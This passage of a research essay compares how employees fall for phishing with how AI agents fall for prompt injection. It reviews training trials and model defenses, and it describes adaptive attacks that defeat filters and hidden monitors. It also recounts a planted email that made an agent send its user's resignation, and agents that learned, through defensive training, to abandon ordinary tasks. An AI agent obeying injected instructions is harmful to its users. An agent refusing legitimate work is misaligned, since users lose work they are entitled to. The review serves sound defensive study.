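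These experiments had no human participants. Some researchers have given people and agents the same material, but they studied dark patterns, which are interface designs, such as a paid extra already selected at checkout, that steer users toward choices they would not otherwise make. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), these designs steered people in 31% to 33% of tasks and agents in more than 70%. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, but the results for agents differed. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh found that default options, suggestions and highlighting influenced models' choices much more than people's, which lends some support to the *DECEPTICON* result.

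Letting a model reason before it acts is the nearest equivalent to telling a person to slow down, but its effects are inconsistent. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collected attacks, 30% worked on the model Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. But in *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns became more effective as models reasoned more. This may be because reasoning helps when a model uses it to question a request, but does harm when the model uses it only to carry the request out.

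### Colleagues and copies

Even if people and models fell for the same emails, the damage would spread differently, because employees differ from one another. Hydari and colleagues analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from stable differences between people, which may include how demanding their jobs are.

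Copies of a model, unlike employees, share their weaknesses. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has a separate 10% chance of acting on any phishing email. Nearly every email will then deceive about 100 of them. Now suppose that an attacker has ten injected emails, one of which always works on a certain model and nine of which never do. If the attacker sends all ten to 1,000 agents that use the model, one email will compromise every agent and the others will compromise none. The average is still 100 per email, but the attacker can test all ten on a private copy of the model first and send only the one that works.

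Real agents are not quite this uniform, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they repeated it on the same model, though at least half of the repeats succeeded on the Claude and GPT models. Results also depend on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites phishing failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% for people in simulations, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time under some system prompts. Those prompts were chosen to make the agents fail, so the figure shows how much configuration matters rather than how agents normally perform. One email could therefore compromise a large share of the agents that read it, even if it might not compromise them all. At the 50% rate in OpenAI's example, about 500 of 1,000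 identically configured agents would carry out the planted instruction.

Models from different companies also share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Using several models therefore gives a company limited protection, because an attack developed against the most resistant one may well work on the rest.

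### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Ho and colleagues report that the hospital sent employees 147,901 simulated phishing emails, about 7.5 each, and that the average failure rate was 12.7%. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition.

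| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital employees | 12.7% | 7.5 on average | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The observed figures are all lower than the prediction, which suggests that successful attacks cluster. Some employees clicked repeatedly while others never did. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 1% of staff would have failed four or more tests, but 3.5% did. Embedded training can't explain why fewer people than predicted clicked at all, because employees saw it only after their first click. If lapses of attention explain the clicks, some employees must be more prone to lapses or have jobs that cause more of them, because otherwise failures would have been spread more evenly.

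For the model, the shortfall is small after 10 attempts and very large after 100. A simple mixture of vulnerable and invulnerable targets reproduces this. Suppose attackers could breach 63% of the test's targets, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and could never breach the other 37%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, almost exactly as observed. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers too, and some of the clustering may come from attackers trying similar things each time. But the formula's assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is clearly wrong.

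The public competition shows the same clustering. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. If the attempts were spread evenly and each had that chance of success, attackers would be expected to succeed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in only 13 of the 37, or 35%.

These figures are out of date, since Opus 4.5 is from November 2025 and the rates quoted earlier for Claude Opus 5 are much lower. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt would imply 3.0% within fifteen if attempts were independent. The observed rate was 2.0%, so there may be some clustering there as well.

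Clustering means that a low average can hide a high risk. In the mixture above, a developer whose agent was among the vulnerable 63% would almost certainly see it fail within 100 attempts, although the average attack success rate for a single attempt was under 5%. Clustering also affects what an attacker should try next. After several failures with one employee, the attacker can write to a colleague who may be easier to deceive. Another copy of the same agent doing the same task is much less likely than a colleague to respond differently, so the attacker would do better to try a different task or a different kind of attack.

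## Whether training employees has a lasting effect

The first tests of teaching people the warning signs of phishing had good results, although such teaching should not help much if employees click because they are busy. In 2007 Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues evaluated embedded training, which is based on the theory that people learn best when they make a real decision and get immediate feedback on it. In the laboratory experiments of this period, which Ho and colleagues review, volunteers did role-playing exercises. They became better at identifying phishing, remembered what they had learned for at least several days, and learned more from repeated rounds.

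Results from real workplaces were harder to interpret. Kumaraguru's group, and later Hillman and colleagues, saw failure rates fall over successive simulations, but neither study had a true control group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. Caputo and colleagues included a control group in a 2014 trial and found no significant difference, over three rounds of simulated phishing, between employees who saw a training page and those who did not.

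Even when training improves people's scores, the improvement fades. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues studied 409 employees of a German public administration that had just introduced an awareness program. The employees did significantly better than before the program after four months, but not after six. Some of the same researchers later tested people at five months and still found an improvement. Ho and colleagues' review estimates that the benefit is gone after four to five months, which seems slightly too short given these results. Either way, an employee who takes a course once a year would be without its benefit for about half the year.

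Quizzes and sorting tasks measure what people know when they are paying attention, which may not predict well what they do with a full inbox. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) compared training's effects on knowledge and behavior in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 69 studies of all kinds of cybersecurity training. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. That is a large effect. It improved behavior by only 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero or considerable.

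The studies behind these figures were often weak. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (2023), by the same three researchers, covered 142 papers and found that most studies reported success whatever the training method. But most of the studies were not experiments. They usually tested the same people before and after training, the samples were often small, and many participants were not employees. The search for the meta-analysis ended in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so the meta-analysis could not include several of the largest workplace trials.

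### Trials with an untrained group

In one of those large trials, employees assigned to embedded training failed more often than those who weren't. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company randomly chose half of them to see a training page after a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling the small programs inside an attached file. The page explained the mistake, pointed out the warning signs in that email and offered a video and quizzes, but employees didn't have to read it. The company also randomly varied whether employees saw warnings on the emails and what feedback they got on their reports, which made 12 groups.

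The half with training clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 3,087 times, or about 5.2%, for the half without it. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 against 2,155. These counts include first failures, which the training page cannot have influenced because nobody saw it until after they had failed. Repeat clicking is the more relevant comparison, and the trained half did worse there too, with 801 people clicking on at least two emails against 647.

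A questionnaire at the end of the trial suggested a reason, though only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received it completed it, so the answers are weak evidence. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that a security system had just caught a real attack. One employee described this misunderstanding in the later interviews by Lain and colleagues. People who think the company will catch any mistake have less reason to be careful.

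The hospital trial by Ho and colleagues gives a more favorable result, and its design makes it the most informative of these studies. The hospital system sent each employee one simulated email a month, using ten lures in all, and divided employees at random into five groups of about 3,950. After clicking, the control group saw an error page, two groups saw a static page of advice, and two got an interactive exercise with questions about the warning signs in an email. One static page and one exercise were generic, while the others dealt with the email the employee had just clicked on.

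Training helped, but only a little. On average the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. In relative terms, a trained employee was 9.5% less likely to fail, with a confidence interval from 5% to about 14%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. None of the four kinds of training was consistently the best. The figures for five of the lures show how little training changed compared with the choice of email:

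| Lure | Failure rate without training | Failure rate with training (mean of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut failures on the account email by two thirds but made almost no difference on the vacation email, which nearly a third of employees in every group fell for. On the dress code email, training reduced clicks by about three in every hundred, to 27. An attacker can look for the lure that works best, even if the employer tested employees with lures of average difficulty.

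Members of the hospital's control group had to take the same yearly security course as everyone else, and the error page may have made some of them suspicious. The trial therefore measures what embedded training adds to an existing program, and most large employers have to decide whether to make that addition.

Ho and colleagues ran a second test using the yearly course. Employees took it at different times of year, so on any given day some had finished it within the past month and others more than a year earlier. Their failure rates were about the same. The odds of failing were 0.2% lower for each additional 30 days since the course, whereas they would have risen if the course had helped and the benefit had faded.

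The lack of a recency effect could also mean that the course had a permanent benefit. There was no untrained group to test this against, because everyone had to take the course. But a permanent benefit is hard to believe, since even knowledge faded within months in the quiz studies. More likely, the course never had much effect on clicking.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested courses at an American financial technology company. The company randomly assigned employees to watch training videos and pass a quiz, to watch the videos and then practice on sample emails, or to have no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 employees who completed the study then received one simulated phishing email within three months. The failure rate was 10.6% after the videos alone, 10.4% after the videos and practice, and 9.8% without training. The differences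 were not statistically significant.

This result is too weak to support the paper's title. The company needed most of its staff to complete their yearly training for regulatory reasons, so the untrained group had only 462 people. In a group of that size, chance could easily shift the failure rate by almost three percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but not one as small as the 1.7 points that Ho and colleagues found.

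Rozema and Davis also rated their emails on the NIST Phish Scale. Failure rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones, a far larger difference than any between the groups. The effect of training seemed to be 9 to 10 percentage points more favorable on hard emails than on easy ones. There are reasons to doubt this pattern, which would otherwise be the study's most encouraging result because hard emails are the dangerous ones. Fewer than 170 untrained employees received hard emails, assuming they received them in the same proportion as everyone else. Training also appeared to increase clicks on easy emails, which is difficult to explain, and its effect did not improve steadily with difficulty in the hospital data.

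### The effect of a reminder

Embedded training teaches the warning signs, reminds people that phishing exists, and lets them know that somebody noticed their mistake. Lain and colleagues designed their six-week trial to separate these effects. Employees failed a test if they submitted login details; clicking alone did not count. Some who failed saw the usual training page at once. Others got an email the next morning that told them about the failure and gave them a week to complete the training. Another group got no lesson after a first failure, only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would make training compulsory. Employees in the control group never learned that they had failed.

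| What happened after a failure | Employees who failed at least once | Share who failed two tests | Share who failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning of compulsory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once and the warning | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Every form of feedback worked better than none. The warning alone worked at least as well as the training page, and adding the page to the warning did not improve results significantly. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content. Many employees they interviewed also said that what helped them was a periodic nudge to stay alert.

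The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. No group received a reminder alone. The warning email also contained a threat and involved the employee's manager, so employees may have responded to the prospect of consequences. The advantage of the immediate training page over silence is mostly in the last column and rests on small numbers, since 7.9% is 10 people and 0.7% is one. Immediate training also had no significant effect on how often people clicked, which was the measure of failure at the hospital.

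The trials may disagree partly because a failed test acts as a reminder, making people watchful for only a few weeks. Lain and colleagues point out that studies finding no benefit from training had left more time between emails. Feedback had a clear effect in the six-week trial, where emails came about two weeks apart. Training had a small effect at the hospital, where they came about a month apart, and no benefit in the 15-month trial, where they came about two months apart. The trials also differed in their employers, lures and definitions of failure, so this pattern is suggestive at most. But it agrees with earlier estimates, cited by Lain and colleagues, that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts between 10 and 30 days.

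An employer could keep renewing such an effect with reminders, but that is different from teaching people something they keep using. Repeated reminders would also take up more of employees' attention, which is already scarce. Some of the employees interviewed wanted more frequent tests, while others objected to another demand on their time.

### What a click does to the next one

Hydari and colleagues show that lists of repeat clickers, which many employers keep and take as evidence about whether training works, can mislead. At the university they studied, everyone who clicked immediately saw a lesson, and nobody else did. Among people who had clicked the time before, 20% clicked again, compared with 9% of those who had not. The gap could reflect either a change caused by the click and the lesson or lasting differences between people.

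In a simple comparison that adjusts only for which email came next, the increase after a click is 11.6 percentage points. Hydari and colleagues corrected this figure in two ways, using 192,840 records from almost four years.

The first correction adjusts for employees' past behavior, which influences both whether they click now and whether they click next time. For each record, the researchers made two estimates of how likely the employee was to act as they did, one from basic facts such as job type and one from those facts plus the employee's earlier clicks and reports. They weighted the record by the first estimate divided by the second. A click therefore counts less if the employee has often clicked before, because that history made it likely, and more if the employee has a clean history. After weighting, people who clicked and people who did not had similar histories on average, as they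 would if a coin toss had decided who clicked. This correction alone reduces the increase to 9.8 points.

The second correction adjusts for lasting differences between people. Nobody can measure these completely, so the researchers added indirect signs of them to the statistical model, including whether the person had clicked in the very first campaign, which department they worked in, and what kinds of emails and lessons they had received on average. The increase is 1.4 points with this correction alone and 7.1 points with both. Hydari and colleagues treat these figures as plausible limits for the true effect. If the lower limit is right, lasting differences between employees account for almost 90% of the apparent increase.

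Researchers often account for lasting differences between people by comparing each person only with their own average. Here that method would have given a misleading and opposite answer, that a click made the next one 8.8 percentage points less likely, which a security manager might take as proof that the lessons work. The result is an artifact of having only about ten emails per person. With so few emails, one click raises a person's average enough to make their results in the remaining campaigns look unusually good.

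On the corrected figures, an employee who clicks and sees a lesson becomes somewhat more likely to click next time. The lesson isn't necessarily harmful, because every employee who clicked also saw one, and the data cannot separate the two effects. For example, clicking might form a habit that raises the risk by ten points, and the lesson might undo part of that increase. The corrections also miss any unrecorded change that lasts for some months, such as a heavier workload, which could lead an employee to click several times in a row without one click causing another.

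Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe, much like the false sense of security in the 15-month trial. The increase was larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page (8.0 points) than among those who left within ten seconds (6.9 points). The page's wording also seemed to matter, since the increase almost disappeared when the page combined an emotional appeal with clear instructions for reporting. But employees chose how long to read, and each page was used in only one campaign, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the email that led to it. A trial that assigned pages at random could settle the question.

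### Would better delivery help?

Companies that sell training report falling failure rates, although Lain and colleagues note that these companies do not publish controlled experiments. A seller could blame the disappointing trial results on how employers delivered the training. At the hospital, more than half of the training sessions lasted no longer than ten seconds, which is too short to learn from, and employees completed only about 24% of sessions. The completion rate was no lower for people who had seen training before, so fatigue was not the reason. By contrast, the laboratory volunteers who had done well sometimes spent 15 minutes on their training.

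Embedded training also misses most of the people who need it. In a typical month, about 10% of the hospital's staff failed the test and were offered a lesson, but more than half clicked at least once over the eight months. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

The best evidence for the delivery argument comes from the few hospital employees who finished an interactive exercise. They were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than others in the interactive groups who had not finished one. This could be a selection effect, in which more careful people finish optional exercises and would have clicked less anyway. Ho and colleagues argue that if carefulness were the whole reason, employees who completed the static page should have done better too. Instead, each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with an increase of about 18%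 in the odds of failing.

The two kinds of training took different amounts of effort to finish, which weakens that argument. Employees had to answer every question to complete the interactive exercise, but only had to click a button to complete the static page. Those who finished the exercise may therefore have been unusually conscientious. Selection also affects the figure for static lessons, since only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that selection could explain both results.

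Even if the whole 19% came from learning and an employer could get everyone to finish the exercise, the gain would be modest. At the hospital's average failure rate of 12.7%, the training would prevent between two and three clicks per hundred emails and leave about ten.

Making training compulsory is the obvious way to get people to finish it. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* to address the objection that training in the 15-month trial was voluntary. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same European owner throughout 2024. The companies sent about one simulated phishing email a month, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to regular work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the compulsory courses began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

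A fall by half is much larger than anything in the randomized trials. But Tóth and colleagues had no untrained control group, and they sent different groups of employees different email templates at different times. Failure rates for the 31 templates ranged from 0% to 36%. The starting figure comes from January alone, so a few unusually persuasive emails that month could account for much of the later decline. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on vacation and not reading their mail.

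Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again, and they credit the immediate feedback. But in the 15-month trial, where half of the participants never saw a training page, 69% of those who clicked once did not click again. Most people who fail one of a handful of tests will not fail another, with or without training.

New employees' results give some support to the program. In the months when they joined, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, so they failed at roughly three times the rate of their colleagues. They had already passed an introductory security course, so the course alone had not made them as careful as the others. Their colleagues may have done better because they had experience with the monthly tests, or because they had worked at the company long enough to tell which requests were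 normal.

Other attempts to make training compulsory have been less successful. Employees in Rozema and Davis's trial had to complete their courses but clicked about as often as the untrained group. In the six-week trial, compulsory training made no significant difference to people who had already failed twice, but there were only about 20 of them, and they received at most one more email after the training. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues of employees at another American healthcare organization who had failed at least five tests in two years. After an intensive compulsory course, these employees still failed more often than their colleagues, but they had started from a much higher rate, so the course may still have helped.

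None of these studies compared a year of frequent, compulsory, interactive lessons with no training in randomly assigned groups, which is the test defenders of training would need. Such a program might do better than the ones in the trials. Until someone shows that it does, an employer can expect failing a phishing test to make people more careful for a few weeks, and embedded training to prevent perhaps one or two clicks per hundred emails. There is good evidence that employees learn to recognize phishing, but little evidence that this knowledge still protects them months later.

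## Whether training models has a lasting effect

A model's training does not fade over time, so the test of a lasting effect is how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks. Early training methods failed that test almost completely. Recent results are much better, but none of them comes from comparing trained and untrained versions of the same model against a strong attacker.

### How developers change the weights

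In every method, the developer inserts an injection into an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox, and then adjusts the model's weights to make good behavior on the resulting task more likely. The methods differ mainly in how they define good behavior.

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then anything a tool returns. Training on conflicts between these sources is meant to teach the model to follow the higher-ranking one. OpenAI built the hierarchy into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. When He and colleagues tried static attacks on that model, the attack success rate averaged 47.3% on one benchmark and 22.3% on another, so the model was still easy to attack. The hierarchy may have helped, but they had no version of the model without it for comparison.

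StruQ, also from 2024, uses supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. The developer runs the model on the clean task and records its actions, then inserts an injection and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. At each step, training reduces this quantity:

−log *p*(recorded action | everything the model has read, including the injection)

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives the recorded action, so it falls from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9. Reducing it makes the recorded action more likely, which pushes the model to behave as if the injection were not there.

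SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train models on pairs of answers to the same task, which contains an injection. One answer does what the user asked and the other follows the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answer. The agent tries the poisoned task several times, and a program checks each attempt. In the version that He and colleagues describe, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. The program then scores each attempt against the others:

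score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of six attempts earn the reward. The average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the successful attempts score about +1.4 and the others about −0.7. Training makes the agent's choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This lets the agent learn from its own mistakes, which a recording of correct behavior may not contain.

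### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign models were trained on attacks written by hand or built from templates, which left open whether they could resist other attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve published defenses, three of which rely on training. Ten deal with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

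The automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacking program proposes several injections, scores how well each works on the defended model, and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in three ways. One was a genetic search, in which a language model repeatedly altered earlier attempts. Another used reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model itself. The third used the target model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

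| Type of defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks some of the text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO (jailbreaks) |
| Training | Changes the model's weights | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) |
| Filtering | Has a separate classifier check the text | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
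| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The secret checks look for signs that a model is following instructions in outside text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows, and treats a failure to repeat the word as evidence of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that the agent makes in both runs. Attackers succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of how it worked.

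Meta-SecAlign is the clearest example of how little a test on known attacks can reveal. Its developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, but the genetic search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Against the trained models, the attacker that used reinforcement learning mostly imitated the developer's instructions, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can give it authority inside a model.

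Nasr and colleagues had expected this from earlier work on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images did not protect it from new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when researchers searched for the most damaging images during training and trained on those, and even then they resisted only the kinds of changes included in the search.

The attackers in this study had advantages that few real ones would have. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort it would take. Attackers who faced a filter could also see its confidence score. Someone who sends a single prewritten injection to a model trained with Meta-SecAlign will probably fail, so the training offers some protection, but it does not last once an attacker is willing to experiment. Nasr and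 colleagues observe that defenses with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Even the automated attacks could make a defense appear stronger than it was. On a selected group of scenarios and defenses, the genetic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Training against an automated attacker

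If a fixed set of attacks is the problem, developers can try to keep producing new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before choosing an injection, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model has better information than outside attackers do.

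In one of the attacks it found, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. Other attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps. Some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human red-teamers nor outside researchers had reported.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work against it, and in December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a model trained this way. The company published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so its account is good evidence that an automated attacker can discover new attacks but doesn't show how much the training helped.

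OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and plans to repeat the cycle indefinitely. Employees need constant reminders too, but updating a model takes up none of its users' attention.

### Many attacks, few strategies

The PIPETTE study provides the missing before-and-after comparison, but for much smaller models. It began by running two published automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each attacker was tested on the same 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.8% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.4% and produced 4,282.

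The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, which they had not used in training, with three attacks that were also new to the models. One attack was static, and the other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts on each pair. For each copy, the researchers reported the highest of the three attack success rates.

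With reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task on 47.5% of the pairs, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues also tried supervised training and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below gives results for attacks they later collected with their own attacker.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
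|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Each pair of tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points, so in three of the four rows PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two pairs. PISmith's collection was clearly worse in one row and slightly better in another. PISmith's greater success as an attacker did not produce a reliably better defense, though these results don't show that more attacks make training worse. The percentages also don't measure ordinary risk, because the researchers chose pairs on which static attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B.

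He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. An automated attacker earns a reward for every success, so once it finds a strategy that works, such as persuading the agent that its original task is finished, it does better by reusing that strategy than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or other features of the text. RL-Hammer's attacker could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text without changing its strategy. The model is then trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

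Testing this explanation required a way to compare strategies rather than wordings. For each successful attack, a language model wrote a short description of how the injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, **x**, and searched for 32 basic strategies, **d**₁ to **d**₃₂, that could be combined to reproduce the descriptions:

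**x** ≈ γ₁**d**₁ + γ₂**d**₂ + … + γ₃₂**d**₃₂

The search minimizes the error in this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the weights γ. The penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so each description is a mixture of only a few strategies. The resulting set of strategies is called a dictionary. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explained an attack from outside the collection.

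RL-Hammer's dictionary leveled off at a score of about 0.20 for attacks on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for attacks on Llama. PISmith's dictionary stopped improving or got slightly worse after the first 50 of its 250 training steps. In both cases, most of the later attacks added little that would help explain an unfamiliar one. He et al. say they have not checked the ratings against human judgment, and that a lack of variety may not be the only cause of the weak training results.

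PIPETTE's attacker earns an additional reward for new strategies:

additional reward = success × (1 − dictionary score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. A successful attack that the dictionary explains completely gets no extra reward, while one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets none however original it is, so the attacker can't gain by writing nonsense. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, which stops the attacker from collecting the reward again by reusing one.

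The dictionary scores eventually reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama, and training on these attacks gave the best result in every row of the table. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than the other tools, 8,299 for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, so variety may not fully explain these results. But PISmith had already shown that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defense.

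He and colleagues then combined this collection with an improved form of reinforcement learning and tested the complete method on three models. The table gives the attack success rates of the two adaptive searches, a tree search followed by a version of the genetic search that Nasr and colleagues used. SecOPD is a 2026 method that trains a model to act on poisoned content as it would on clean content.

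| Model | Without additional training | With an earlier method | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | 2.5%, 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 0%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0%, 70.0% | 15.0%, 30.0% (SecOPD) | 2.5%, 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0%, 92.5% | not tested | 5.0%, 10.0% |

The reductions are large and occurred on tasks and attacks that were not in the training data. They are the best evidence here that training can do more than teach a model to recognize known attacks. However, the attacker that wrote the injections was fairly weak. It was a model with only four billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

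Results for Meta-SecAlign suggest that the attacker's strength matters. The genetic search succeeded against it on 12.5% of the pairs in this study, compared with 96% when Nasr and colleagues ran theirs. The two studies used different selections of tasks and perhaps different versions of the trained model, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. But in this study the search succeeded on only 17.5% of pairs even against the untrained Llama, which suggests that it missed many attacks that would have worked. A stronger attacker could probably exceed the 0% to 10% range for PIPETTE, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they did not retrain the hardened models on any weaknesses that remained.

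Employees who have practiced on only one kind of lure may have a similar problem, since training at the hospital helped much more with some emails than with others. This may suggest that employers should also use more varied lures.

The comparison between employees and models does not extend to why they fail. Employees interviewed after the Swiss trial mostly blamed their workload, which more varied lures would not reduce. A model may fail mainly because of a gap in its training, which a developer can fill with thousands of attacks without interrupting anyone's work.

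### Agents that abandon their work

Training can also make an agent worse at its job. He and colleagues gave each model 97 ordinary, attack-free tasks from AgentDojo. The untrained Llama finished 39, but it finished only 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16 after training on PISmith's. The trained Llama's attack success rates of 15% and 20% are therefore much weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because an agent that struggles with ordinary tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too. Qwen3-4B lost less, falling from 60 tasks to 48 or 52.

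This is probably because genuine emails and documents are full of instructions, such as requests to send a colleague a file or fill in a web form. An agent trained on poisoned content may learn to refuse or stop whenever it reads something phrased as a command. Supervised training does little to correct this, because the recorded examples contain only the right actions and give the agent no feedback after a mistake.

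Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own actions, and it preserved more of the agents' ability. With RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama finished 29 tasks and Qwen3-4B finished 53. But each attempt gets only one reward. An agent that ignores the injection and then gives up on the user's task gets zero, the same as an agent that carries out the attacker's task, although the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

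PIPETTE's improved training deals with this by teaching the agent to reason through whether the latest content contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's request before it acts. Outside content may provide information for the user's task but cannot authorize a new task.

The training also scores individual tokens. The developer planted the injection and so knows exactly which text it is. Software can therefore calculate how likely the model would be to produce each token if someone had told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

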